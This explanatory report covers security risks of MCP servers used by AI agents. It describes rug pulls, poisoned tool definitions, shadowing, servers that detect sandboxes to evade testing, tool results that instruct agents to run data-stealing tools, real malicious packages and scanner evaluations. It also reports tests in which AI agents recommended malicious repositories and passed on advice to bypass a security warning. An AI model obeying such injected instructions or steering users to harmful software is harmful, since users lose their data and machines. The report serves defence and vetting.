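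Finally, a server that contains nothing malicious can still pass on hostile content, as Invariant Labs demonstrated with an issue planted on GitHub. This differs from delayed activation, but the consequence for the user is the same. A reviewer can establish that a server passes on outsiders' text and that the agent also has access to private data. An organisation can then keep that text and the private data apart or reduce the agent's permissions, but the hostile text itself will appear only in a live tool result.

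### The arithmetic of a trial run

Suppose that a server misbehaves at random with probability p on each call, and that a tester would notice it. If the calls are independent, the calculation is the same as for repeated attack attempts, and n trial calls reveal the behaviour with probability:

`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

For a server that misbehaves on one call in a thousand, p is 0.001, and the formula gives:

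| Number of calls | Chance of at least one harmful call |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose a server does something harmful on one call in 1,000, at random. A tester who makes 100 calls will probably see nothing and approve it. If 100 employees then make 100 calls each, the company can expect about ten harmful calls. The tester would need about 3,000 calls to have a 95% chance of catching the behaviour. With five calls, the most that Liu and colleagues made per skill, the tester would catch it about once in 200 trials.

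A clean trial is good evidence against frequent misbehaviour. A server that misbehaved on 3% of its calls would get through 100 trial calls unnoticed only 4.8% of the time. But this conclusion applies to later use only if the server misbehaves at the same rate after the trial as during it.

A program that recognises the test environment breaks this link, because it can have one probability of misbehaving in the sandbox and another on a user's computer. If the first is zero, no number of trial calls will detect the misbehaviour, and a clean result gives no information about the second. A program can also escape detection without recognising the sandbox. For example, 1,000 trial calls will miss harm that begins with the 1,001st call, and no number of calls will reveal harm that begins on a date after the test.

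A tester can make the trial more like real use, for example by using realistic accounts, running it for longer or setting the clock forward. Each step removes one difference between the test and normal use, but the tester doesn't know which difference the program's behaviour depends on. The operator of a remote server receives the test calls and may be able to recognise the tester's account.

### What undecidability does and does not imply

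There is also a mathematical limit on what code analysis can establish. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) notes that, under Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. "Never sends a private key to a stranger" is such a property. A property is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program has it.

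*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a gatekeeper that reads an AI agent's programs before they run. The argument uses a program that carries out some computation and then performs a forbidden action. The program is safe exactly when the computation never ends. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore recognise every computation that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed to be impossible.

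One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The program checks these numbers in order and performs a forbidden action if it finds an exception. It is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so certifying it would mean proving the conjecture. If the program is unsafe, running it for long enough will reveal the violation, but no amount of running it will prove that it is safe.

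Despite these results, some properties of some programs can be proved. For example, it may be easy to certify that a weather server will not open local files if it contains no instructions for doing so and cannot load further code. Partial analysis is also still useful. An analyser can reject every program it cannot prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. An analyser can instead report only the flaws it can demonstrate, but it will then miss others.

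Whether a program performs a forbidden action within a time limit, such as its first million steps, is decidable, because a checker can run the program that long and observe what it does. However, Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, do about as much work as running them to the limit. A runtime monitor does not need to predict the forbidden action, because it intercepts the action when the program attempts it.

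Few randomly generated programs delay their harm for long. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching the first eight steps missed up to 30.2% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, while watching 128 steps missed none. This should not reassure MCP users much, because an attacker who writes a malicious server chooses when the harm starts. The attacker doesn't need an unsolved problem in mathematics to delay it, because a simple date check will get past a short trial.

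Undecidability is a minor part of the case against relying on checks before installation. It limits what a reviewer can determine about a fixed program whose code they have, so it matters only for conditions inside unchanged code. For updates, changed dependencies, remote servers and hostile content, the reviewer lacks the necessary information. For example, even a perfect analyser could not examine an update that the attacker has not written yet.

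### CVE-2025-54136: an approval tied to a name

The obvious remedy for later changes is to tie each approval to the exact content approved. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point describe how they found a flaw in Cursor that shows what can happen without this safeguard.

A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve a new entry, but it recorded the approval under the entry's name alone. Someone with write access to a shared project could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and later replace the command. Cursor then ran the new command each time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again. Charikov and colleagues used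 this in a test to gain lasting remote access to the victim's machine.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks one thing and later uses another. SentinelOne, a security company, classifies the Cursor flaw this way in its vulnerability database.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the flaw. When Charikov and colleagues tested the new version, though, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needed write access to the shared project or to files on the victim's computer. The US cybersecurity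 agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment of 4 August.

The fix ties approval to the configuration's text, but not to the program it refers to. If the command runs the newest version of a package, the package can change while the configuration stays exactly the same.

### Pinning, signed definitions and renewed review

Defenders of early checks can reply that a check remains valid as long as the thing checked cannot change unnoticed. For a local server, existing tools can largely ensure this. The user pins the server's package to one version and keeps a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency and usually its hash. The installer then rejects anything else. If the reviewer examined the same files, no new version or changed dependency can take effect unless the user approves it.

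Tool definitions need separate treatment because the server sends them while it runs. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) criticises MCP for having no built-in version pinning or hashes for tool descriptions. Separate software can fill this gap. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan as a pre-deployment check that also pins trusted tools. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a wrapper, built by Trail of Bits, that sits between the host and a server. It blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its instructions and tool definitions, then stores the approved text. If a tool's description later changes, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves it again.

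This method, called trust on first use, depends on the quality of the first review. A user who overlooks a poisoned definition in that review will pin it as the trusted version.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), propose building such checks into MCP itself. The provider signs each tool definition, including its description, input schema, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and compares the definition with the one the user approved. The client asks for approval again if the version number is new or the content has changed under the old number. It stores a hash of each approved definition for the next comparison.

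The signature makes it hard for an impostor to pass off a tool as another provider's. In a rug pull, however, the provider is the attacker and holds the signing key. Bhatt and colleagues describe a "Daily Wallpaper" tool whose operator keeps the label "v1.0" but changes the server's code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial information. To catch changes behind an unchanged description, they suggest that the signed definition include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the responses it returns.

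The API hash detects changes to that contract, but the wallpaper tool could search the documents without changing its requests or responses. ETDI requires a new version whenever a tool's functionality changes, but a dishonest provider can ignore this rule because the client cannot see changes to hidden code. The paper supports ETDI with a security argument and prototype code, but no attack experiments. Tool providers and client developers would also need to adopt the design and manage signing keys.

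*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a similar signed document for a whole server, which the host verifies before connecting. Its specification states that admitting a server must not count as authorising all its tools. The paper also acknowledges that public MCP servers do not yet publish such documents, so a host must use a locally signed substitute.

The protection that each measure gives against the five kinds of later harm is as follows:

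| Source of later harm | Pinned server package | Lock file for dependencies | ETDI | Renewed review at each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a local server | Blocks it until the user accepts the update | No effect on the server's own code | Detects a new definition or version number, but not a change in code alone | Can catch it if the reviewer recognises the harm |
| Changed dependency | No effect if the installer fetches dependencies separately | Blocks it until the user accepts the change | No effect if the definition stays the same | Can catch it if the reviewer also reads the dependency |
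| Remote server altered by its operator | No effect | No effect | Detects a changed definition or API contract | Can catch only changes that the user can see |
| Condition inside unchanged code | No effect | No effect | No effect | No change occurs to prompt a review |
| Hostile content through an honest server | No effect | No effect | No effect | No change occurs to prompt a review |

For a local server, pinning and a lock file, both familiar to programmers, close two of the five routes almost completely. They also make a good source review more valuable, since the reviewed code is the code that runs. An organisation that pins everything still has to deal with conditions the reviewer missed, hostile content, and the hidden code of remote servers.

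Pinning also delays repairs. Shen and colleagues describe a serious flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used connection program, that let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer. Someone who had pinned an affected version would have kept the flaw until they approved a fixed version. An organisation therefore has to keep accepting updates, and it can't rely on the first review to show that an updated version is safe.

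Reviewing a server again whenever it changes takes time and attention. Trail of Bits notes that the provider of a large and complex service may update its MCP server every time the service's interface changes. Users who see frequent approval requests may start to approve them without reading them, or turn the protection off. For servers that change often, Trail of Bits recommends that security engineers review the changes centrally.

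## Tests of marketplaces, scanners and human reviewers

An organisation without its own security engineers has to rely on someone else's review. A marketplace, a website that lists MCP servers for people to install, could review each server once for all its users. In June 2025, *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three of the largest marketplaces did so. At the time, Smithery.ai listed over 7,000 servers, MCP.so over 13,000 and Glama over 5,000.

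The researchers submitted a server with a single weather tool. When an agent called it, the tool ran a function whose name differed by one letter from that of a harmless function higher up in the file. An attacker could have put any code in that function, but the researchers included nothing harmful, and they stated in the project's README that the server simulated malicious behaviour.

All three marketplaces accepted the server without a warning. MCP.so showed no security labels at the time, while Smithery marked servers as "scanned" once its automated tools had inspected them. Glama labeled this server "safe to use".

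The test shows that no person or program at the three marketplaces acted on a plain warning in the README. It is weaker evidence about their code scanning, because the suspicious function was harmless and a scanner could reasonably have approved it. It did not test delayed activation, since the function ran on the first call.

The marketplaces asked mainly for the server's name and GitHub address and kept no copy of the code. A developer can therefore change the code after the server is listed, so a label may not match the version that later users receive.

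OX Security, an Israeli application security company, ran a larger test. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review. OX published these findings on 15 April 2026, according to SoftwareSeni, ten months after the first test. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the result is consistent with the academic researchers' findings. Neither test measured how long a harmful listing would have stayed up or how many people would have installed it.

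### OX Security's dispute with Anthropic

OX's main complaint was about the commands in a host's configuration that start local servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a program with a setting for adding a custom local server. Anyone who can write such a setting can make the machine run any command, even one that doesn't start an MCP server.

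This matters mainly when a company runs the host as an online service and outsiders can reach the setting, because users who configure their own laptops could run the command anyway. The researchers say they executed commands on six live services of companies with paying customers. They also report more than 30 disclosures to developers and 10 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) rated critical or high.

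OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls the problem an architectural decision rather than a coding error, and claims that it exposes up to 200,000 servers and more than 150 million downloads. These are the company's own upper estimates, and downloads are not users. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, lists the four changes the company wanted:

- Hosts would run only what a manifest declares, instead of any command string.
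- They would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly marked dangerous mode before a configuration could use changing arguments.
- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity someone had verified.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to MCPProxy (2026), the blog of an MCP proxy maker, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", because the local transport exists to start a process and exchange messages with it. Anthropic then updated its security guidance to say that adapters for this transport "should be used with caution", but the researchers considered the update ineffective. LangChain and FastMCP, which provide software for building agents and MCP servers, also told OX that the behaviour was by design.

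Anthropic and OX largely agree about what the software does but disagree about who should check the command. Anthropic is right that a host can't start a local server without running a program. OX's best argument is that thousands of developers now each have to notice the same hazard, whereas a safer default in the official libraries would reach them all. But the proposed block on risky programs would leave a large gap. Many local servers start through `npx`, which downloads a package and runs it, so a host that permits `npx` permits any package on the registry.

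### A study of twenty users

Song and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise malicious servers. They built an imitation marketplace with 13 servers, four of them malicious. One had a poisoned tool definition, one used shadowing, one relied on a rug pull, and one fetched hostile content from an outside source. The 20 participants were mostly students, researchers, developers and security practitioners, and 18 had some familiarity with MCP.

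In the first task, participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent without knowing that any were malicious. They picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. Choosing three of the 13 servers at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so the participants' judgement gave them no visible protection. One participant explained that they had focused on what the servers could do.

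The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. Participants found 1.15 on average. Eight found none, and one, a developer with security experience, found all four. The six who worked in security averaged 2.2, against 0.7 for the others, so expertise seems to help. Fourteen participants relied mainly on reading the source code, so the low scores did not come from a failure to inspect the servers. However, the published results count only the malicious servers found, so a participant who suspected every server would have received a perfect score.

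Finally, participants learned which servers were malicious and tried to explain the attacks. Of the 12 who had found at least one, five correctly explained the poisoned definition and the shadowing attack, but only one explained the rug pull.

The sample was small, and almost a third of the servers were malicious, probably a far higher share than users meet in practice. Song and colleagues expect ordinary users to do worse than their technically trained participants. In interviews, 14 of the 20 participants said star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances made them more trusting. A mistaken "safe to use" label could therefore make users less careful than they would be without one.

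### How scanners work

The simplest scanners use pattern rules to search code and tool definitions for text typical of attacks, such as a command that downloads a file and immediately runs it. Rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but an attacker can reword the text until no rule matches. Other scanners ask a language model whether a definition contains hidden instructions. The model can recognise wording that nobody anticipated, but its answers may vary between runs. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* reports that Cisco's scanner combines the two methods.

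Language models can also examine a whole project. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, in which a model compares a server's project with a list of known risks and writes a report. In another scanner, McpSafetyScanner, one model plays a hacker and a second plays a security auditor.

Code analysis traces data through a program, for instance from a tool's argument to a command that the server runs. The analyser in *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) locates the functions an MCP client can reach, marks where risky data may enter or leave, and traces the data between functions. Its test cases come from public records of vulnerabilities, which are unintended flaws that an outsider can exploit. A malicious server is harder to detect with code analysis if its author has disguised the harmful code.

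Other scanners automate the trial run in a sandbox, where disguised code gives itself away if the trial triggers it.

The security company Snyk now maintains Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan under the name agent-scan, according to AppSec Santa. The scanner's check for changed tool definitions works only while someone keeps scanning.

### Precision, recall and F1

Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tested a sandbox scanner of their own, which the current version of the paper calls SandScope. The scanner plants unique fake secrets in a tool's files and settings, runs the tool, and searches the text that would reach the model. If a planted value turns up there, the scanner has direct evidence of a leak. The researchers tried it on 30 small programs whose correct result they knew:

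| | Scanner reported a problem | Scanner reported nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem present | 16 | 2 |
| No problem present | 0 | 12 |

Precision is the share of reports that are correct. Recall is the share of real problems that the scanner finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

`precision = 16 / (16 + 0) = 100%`

`recall = 16 / (16 + 2) = 88.9%`

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 94.1%`

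F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit everyone who uses a scanner. Someone about to install a server with access to company email will worry more about a miss. A marketplace with thousands of listings may not be able to investigate hundreds of false alarms.

The perfect precision was also measured on only 12 harmless programs. A scanner that wrongly flags one in five harmless programs would still flag none of the 12 about 7% of the time.

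Tan and colleagues built both the scanner and the test set. The programs included harmless tools, leaks of settings and files, and imitations of malware that contacts its operator. None of these categories tests delayed activation. The scanner missed two of the malware imitations, which revealed nothing in the output it reads. It recognised secrets in several simple encodings, but the researchers acknowledge it would miss encrypted or summarised ones.

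Real servers were also hard to run. Of 91 public repositories, the scanner completed a basic trial of only 35, mostly because the others failed to build or start. In a deeper trial, it ran 33 of those 35 and found planted values in the output of 12. Tan and colleagues do not count these as confirmed vulnerabilities, since a tool may simply repeat its input in an error message.

### Two scanners against twelve classes of attack

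In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested scanners built by others, so they had no scanner of their own to promote, though they did create the attacks. They divided attacks into 12 classes by which part of the server carries the malicious material, then used a generator to assemble 120 malicious servers, ten per class, from prepared parts.

The researchers calculate that ten tools and ten documents are enough to produce more than a million different servers, which would defeat a blocklist of known files. But the servers would reuse the same few malicious parts, so a scanner that recognised those parts could catch many of the servers.

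MCP-Scan found only four of the 120 servers, all with poisoned tool definitions. This was partly a matter of design, since it examines definitions and the flow of data between tools but largely ignores code. AI-Infra-Guard, using GPT-4o, did much better:

| Location of the malicious material | Servers found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Start-up code | 10 |
| Code that supplies documents | 10 |
| Code that supplies prompt templates | 10 |
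| Launch command and other configuration | 8 |
| Tool code | 7 |
| Contents of documents | 7 |
| Descriptions of prompt templates | 5 |
| Tool definitions | 4 |
| Tool results | 2 |
| Server's name and description | 0 |
| Descriptions of documents | 0 |

The scanner also did poorly on the remaining class, the text of malicious prompt templates. It was good at finding harmful code and commands but much worse at recognising misleading language.

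Zhao and colleagues' classification includes rug pulls, in the form of launch settings that fetch the newest version each time the server starts. The researchers give no separate scanner results for rug pulls and do not report scanning again after an update.

Each AI-Infra-Guard scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and the results were unstable. MCP-Scan has to start a server to get the server's tool definitions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Anyone scanning an unknown local server should therefore use a sandbox.

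### Connor in the laboratory and in marketplaces

*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests Connor, a scanner that compares what a tool claims to do with what it does. Connor first checks the command that starts the server. A language model then extracts the tool's purpose from its definition, leaving out any injected instructions so that an attacker cannot pass off theft as part of that purpose.

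Next, Connor runs the server in a simulated host and generates requests that an ordinary user might make. The host's agent uses Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers chose because it was especially easy to attack. After every step, GPT-5 examines the agent's actions, the relevant server code and what happened earlier. It can then detect a tool sending out a password that an earlier step collected, even if neither step looks alarming alone.

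The test set contained 134 malicious servers and 130 harmless ones. The researchers had written 114 of the malicious servers themselves, and the rest came from earlier projects. They compared Connor with three other scanners, then ran all four on 1,672 servers from public marketplaces:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | Marketplace servers flagged | Malicious servers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
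| Connor | 98.4% | 91.1% | 94.6% | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 81.8% | 91.0% | 86.2% | 165 | 2 |
| MCPScan (Ant Group) | 75.0% | 69.4% | 72.1% | 577 | 2 |
| MCP-Scan (Invariant Labs) | 60.5% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 212 | 0 |

Connor and AI-Infra-Guard found nearly the same share of malicious servers in the test set, but Connor raised far fewer false alarms.

MCP-Scan had a recall of 58.2% in the Connor test but made only four detections out of 120 in Zhao and colleagues' test, probably largely because the tests were scored differently. Zhao and colleagues required a scanner to identify the actual attack, while the Connor test accepted any alert from MCP-Scan. Based on the reported percentages, MCP-Scan also flagged about 39% of the harmless servers, so many of its correct verdicts may have been luck.

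In the marketplaces, only two of Connor's nine alerts were correct, a precision of 22%. Perhaps one in 800 servers there was malicious, compared with half of those in the laboratory. When malicious servers are that rare, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct alerts. The scanner's false-alarm rate was lower in the marketplaces than in the laboratory, where it wrongly flagged 2 of 130 harmless servers. At the laboratory rate, it would have raised about 26 false alarms in the marketplaces instead of seven.

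One of the two malicious servers, mcp-pdftool-plus, was presented as a PDF reader but gave an outsider remote control of the computer. The other, mcp-server-todo, posed as a to-do list. Its results included an instruction for the agent to call a second tool to diagnose an error, and that tool searched for cryptocurrency wallets and sent them off the computer.

The marketplace trial does not measure how many malicious servers Connor missed, because the researchers describe checking by hand only the servers it flagged. The trial also covered only servers that run without any configuration. This excluded servers that need an account or password, which often have access to valuable data.

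Connor also depends heavily on reading source code. Without that step, its recall dropped from 91.1% to 28.4%. This makes the method a poor fit for remote servers, whose code the user can't see. Connor missed 9 of the 20 malicious servers from other projects. Eight of those nine were built for goals that the researchers had excluded, such as returning false information.

The researchers designed their 114 attacks to take effect within a short chain of tool calls, so Connor's high recall is little evidence that it can detect attacks that activate later. They acknowledge that malicious code may escape detection if it does not run during the trial or needs a particular sequence of tools.

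### Disagreement among eight scanners

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, ran eight popular scanners on a large collection of public servers, of which 37,288 could run in their test environment. Of the servers that the researchers could interact with, 96.89% were flagged by at least one scanner. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because eight scanners that each flagged 35% of servers independently would together flag about 97%.

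When the researchers checked a sample of reports by hand, the scanners' average precision was 45.53%, and the worst scanner's was 10.40%. On average, any two scanners both flagged only 15.66% of the servers that at least one of them flagged. The scanners detected 24.17% of the test cases built from ten known vulnerabilities. These cases tested for mistakes in legitimate servers, so they do not measure how well the scanners find deliberately malicious code.

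Several of the same researchers then presented their own scanner. In *FlowGuard*, An, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticise existing tools for treating suspicious text as proof, when a string that looks like a password, for example, may only be a placeholder. FlowGuard sends a tool chosen inputs and looks for evidence that something harmful happened.

On a benchmark of 1,880 cases in five categories, the tool achieved an F1 of 0.879 for command injection, in which an outsider's input makes the server run a command, and 0.942 for improper file access. It also reported 523 findings on 326 real servers. The researchers were again testing their own tool. Both F1 scores concern flaws that the right input can trigger at once, so they don't measure how well the tool finds code that waits before acting.

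### What vetting catches reliably

Scanners are best at detecting openly harmful code that a local server runs at start-up or during ordinary use. AI-Infra-Guard found all 30 servers with malicious code in their start-up routines, document handlers or prompt handlers. Three of the four scanners in the Connor study flagged both real malicious servers, including the one that combined harmful code with a manipulative tool result. Leaks of planted secrets are also fairly easy to catch when the secret appears in a tool's output.

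Detecting some risks takes almost no judgement. AppSec Santa describes mcp-audit, a tool that checks configuration files for facts such as a remote address without authentication or a package name one letter away from a popular one. These checks produce fewer false alarms than pattern matching because each fact is either present or absent.

These are worthwhile results for a check that takes minutes. To evade such scanners, an attacker has to do the extra work of disguising the code, putting the attack into persuasive language, or delaying it. False alarms are also much less of a burden for an organisation choosing a few servers than for a marketplace, since an engineer can read every report.

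### Marketplace practices since the first test

Most documented responses by marketplaces and registries were to individual reports. PyPI no longer hosts mcp-pdftool-plus, and Connor's developers asked MCP.so to remove its listing of the package. They also reported mcp-server-todo to npm, which hosted it, and to Glama, which listed it, and both confirmed the report. These cases show that a complaint can get attention, but the servers were already public. OX's result suggests that most marketplaces still admitted new servers without review in April 2026.

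Chen and colleagues found that the official MCP registry covers only some of the servers in circulation. They also offer a public lookup service that shows what several scanners reported about a server, how far the scanners agreed, and whether anyone has verified the findings. Users can consult it whichever marketplace they use. Because the scanners' average precision is below one half, an unverified alert is a reason to read the code but does not establish that the server is unsafe.

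## Reported attacks through MCP servers

The scanner Connor found two malicious servers in public marketplaces, but a scan reveals little about how such servers reach their users or what harm they do. Since September 2025, security companies have published more detailed reports on individual cases. Some describe attacks in circulation, in which an attacker had put malicious code or text where ordinary users could come across it. Others describe demonstrations, in which researchers ran an attack to show that a weakness was real.

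### postmark-mcp: an email server that sent extra copies

Postmark is a service that delivers email for other companies' software. The MCP server postmark-mcp lets AI agents send email through it. Postmark's owner, ActiveCampaign, kept the server's code on GitHub but had not released it on npm. On 15 September 2025, someone using the npm account phanpak uploaded a copy to npm under the same name. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the account also maintained 31 other packages.

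The first versions sent email as users expected. On 17 September, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of the user's messages to an address at giftshop.club. Koi, a company that sells protection against malicious packages, discovered the change when its automated system flagged the new version's behaviour. Koi counted 15 ordinary versions before the malicious one. The attack was a rug pull, because anyone who had approved an earlier version and let the package update itself received the altered server.

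Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which came out the same day. The table below follows an invented invoice through its `sendEmail` tool:

| | Tool call from the agent | Email passed to Postmark | Result returned to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | client@example.com | client@example.com | client@example.com |
| Subject | September invoice | September invoice | September invoice |
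| Blind copy | No such argument | An address at giftshop.club | Not mentioned |

The model could not detect the extra recipient because the server's code added the address after receiving the tool call and left it out of the result. The attack involved no prompt injection, and a gateway would have received only an ordinary request to send an email and an ordinary reply.

Snyk advised affected organisations to block giftshop.club on their networks. Blocking the domain alone would not have stopped the copies, because the user's computer contacted only Postmark, whose servers delivered the message to every recipient. Organisations could still check their email logs for the extra address, as both Koi and Snyk recommended. Version 1.0.18 also has a second sending tool, for emails based on templates, without the added line, so Koi's claim that the server copied every email is slightly too broad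 for that version.

A reviewer who read version 1.0.15 before approving it would have found no theft in the code, because the malicious line was added in the next version. Comparing the two versions would have exposed that line, and a user who had pinned 1.0.15 would not have received it. A reviewer could also have rejected the package on its first day by checking who had published it. Postmark states that it had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident, and it advises customers to avoid any package missing from its official documentation.

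The package also behaved normally for a much shorter time than Koi's post suggests. According to Snyk's timeline, it was first uploaded only two days before version 1.0.16, whereas Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, so a company that refused any package less than two weeks old would never have installed it.

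### Recorded downloads and estimated thefts

The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads of postmark-mcp. This figure covers both harmless and malicious versions, and it is not a count of users.

Koi's much larger figures for stolen emails come from a calculation that it calls a "guestimate". It started with 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use. It then treated each of those as a separate organisation sending between 10 and 50 emails a day:

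`1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations`

`300 × 10 to 50 emails = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day`

Only the number of downloads was measured. Koi gives no data for the share in use or the number of emails, and it counts five downloads by the same developer as five separate downloads. If only 20 organisations had used the malicious version, Koi's assumption about email volume would give 200 to 1,000 messages a day.

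Neither Koi nor Snyk names a victim or reports having seen a stolen email. Postmark writes that the package was stealing users' emails but doesn't say how many, although it could probably have counted them because its own servers delivered the blind copies. The code shows that anyone who sent email with the altered tool also sent it to the outside address, but the number of people who did so is unknown. Koi pointed out that removing the package from npm did not remove it from users' computers, so installed copies could keep sending email to the address.

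### Who changed postmark-mcp

Security companies disagree about whether the publisher added the line or someone else had taken over the account. NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) describes the phanpak account as compromised. Koi, which contacted the publisher, treats him as the attacker and describes him as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

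Koi's evidence against the publisher is circumstantial but consistent. The receiving domain appeared to belong to another of his side projects, and the address began with "phan", like the name of the npm account. He deleted the package but did not reply to Koi's questions, although he would have had an obvious reason to reply if his account had been hijacked.

Postmark's statement also fits this explanation. The company blames a malicious actor who created the fake package, built up trust and then added the backdoor, and it does not mention a hijacked account. The primary sources therefore point to the publisher himself, but they do not prove it, because a hijacker who controlled the account from the first upload could have left many of the same traces.

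### Reverse shells on npm and PyPI

A week after postmark-mcp disappeared from npm, researchers were examining a second server, @lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server. The package let an AI agent run commands on the user's computer. It also included reverse shells, which open a connection from the user's computer to an attacker's so that the attacker can run commands on the user's computer.

According to Koi, the package was harmless when its publisher released it on 6 September 2025. An update on 30 September added two reverse shells, one that opened during installation and another whenever the server ran. The agent's own tool continued to work. Koi found the package while scanning marketplaces. It reports hundreds of installs but does not name a victim or establish what the attacker did with the access.

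The installation script is particularly dangerous to people who vet servers, because a reviewer who installed the malicious version on a work computer to try it would have given the attacker access before any tool call. A sandbox trial therefore has to include the installation.

On 19 October, the software company JFrog reported three similar servers on PyPI, with 1,600 downloads between them. In *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI*, Korolevski (2025) found that all three connected to the same outside address as the npm package, which suggests a common operator. Korolevski mentions no harmless earlier version, so these packages appear to have been malicious from the start.

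A code review could have caught them easily. The command that opened the reverse shell was in plain text, and the program ran it immediately before starting the MCP server. The author even wrote in the README, in Chinese, that the server connects to a specified outside address when it starts. Korolevski thinks the author may have disclosed this to make the connection look legitimate.

The npm package was different, because before 30 September its code contained nothing malicious for a reviewer to find.

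Other packages have attacked users at installation. The Hacker News' *ThreatsDay* (2026) describes @copilot-mcp/apex, an npm package whose installer put a password stealer on Apple computers. The stealer showed a fake system prompt to get the user's password, then collected browser logins, cloud credentials and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that a variant of the self-spreading Shai-Hulud malware hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI in June 2026.

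### FakeGit: hundreds of imitation projects

A much larger campaign used imitation rather than updates to trusted packages. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that Island, which makes a browser for businesses, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or agent skills. Island named the campaign FakeGit and found that this wave peaked in April 2026.

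The attackers copied real projects and developers' profiles. One account's name differed by a single character from a known developer's. The attackers then offered a ZIP file containing malware called SmartLoader. Once a user ran it, SmartLoader installed a second program that stole passwords and active login sessions.

Island also found over 600 listings for these repositories in public AI registries, including Glama and MCP.so, which had both accepted Song and colleagues' test server in 2025. Some registries copied a repository's README and its malicious download link, so users saw the link on a site they might trust more than an unknown GitHub account.

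By July 2026, users and automated programs had downloaded files from about 200 of the repositories more than 14 million times. Island's figure covers the whole campaign and does not count the fake MCP servers separately. Downloading the ZIP file does no harm until someone runs the malware in it, so the number of infected computers is unknown.

Island then tested whether AI agents would lead people to the fake projects. When its researchers asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository as their first choice. In one run of another search, Claude Code recommended a legitimate skill but also passed on the malicious repository's instructions, including advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it examined the repository more closely and refused to recommend it. These results come from researchers' tests, but the malicious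 repositories were in circulation.

FakeGit's malware was already in the download and did not depend on delayed activation, so examining the download in a sandbox or checking the publisher's identity could have caught it. But the agent's recommendation makes users less likely to check, because they may assume the agent has already compared the options.

### Deadbugz: harmful definitions after three calls

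On the evening of 10 August 2026, someone using the GitHub account zellkernel submitted 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, describes the campaign. Seventeen of the pull requests added a remote MCP server to a project's configuration. Four would have made the host run a hidden Python file on the user's computer, and two were submissions to directories.

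The server called itself productivity-suite. It offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it, and it kept a separate count of each client's calls. The attack worked in several steps:

1. The client connected and received two harmless tool definitions.
2. The agent made three ordinary calls, and the server returned ordinary results.
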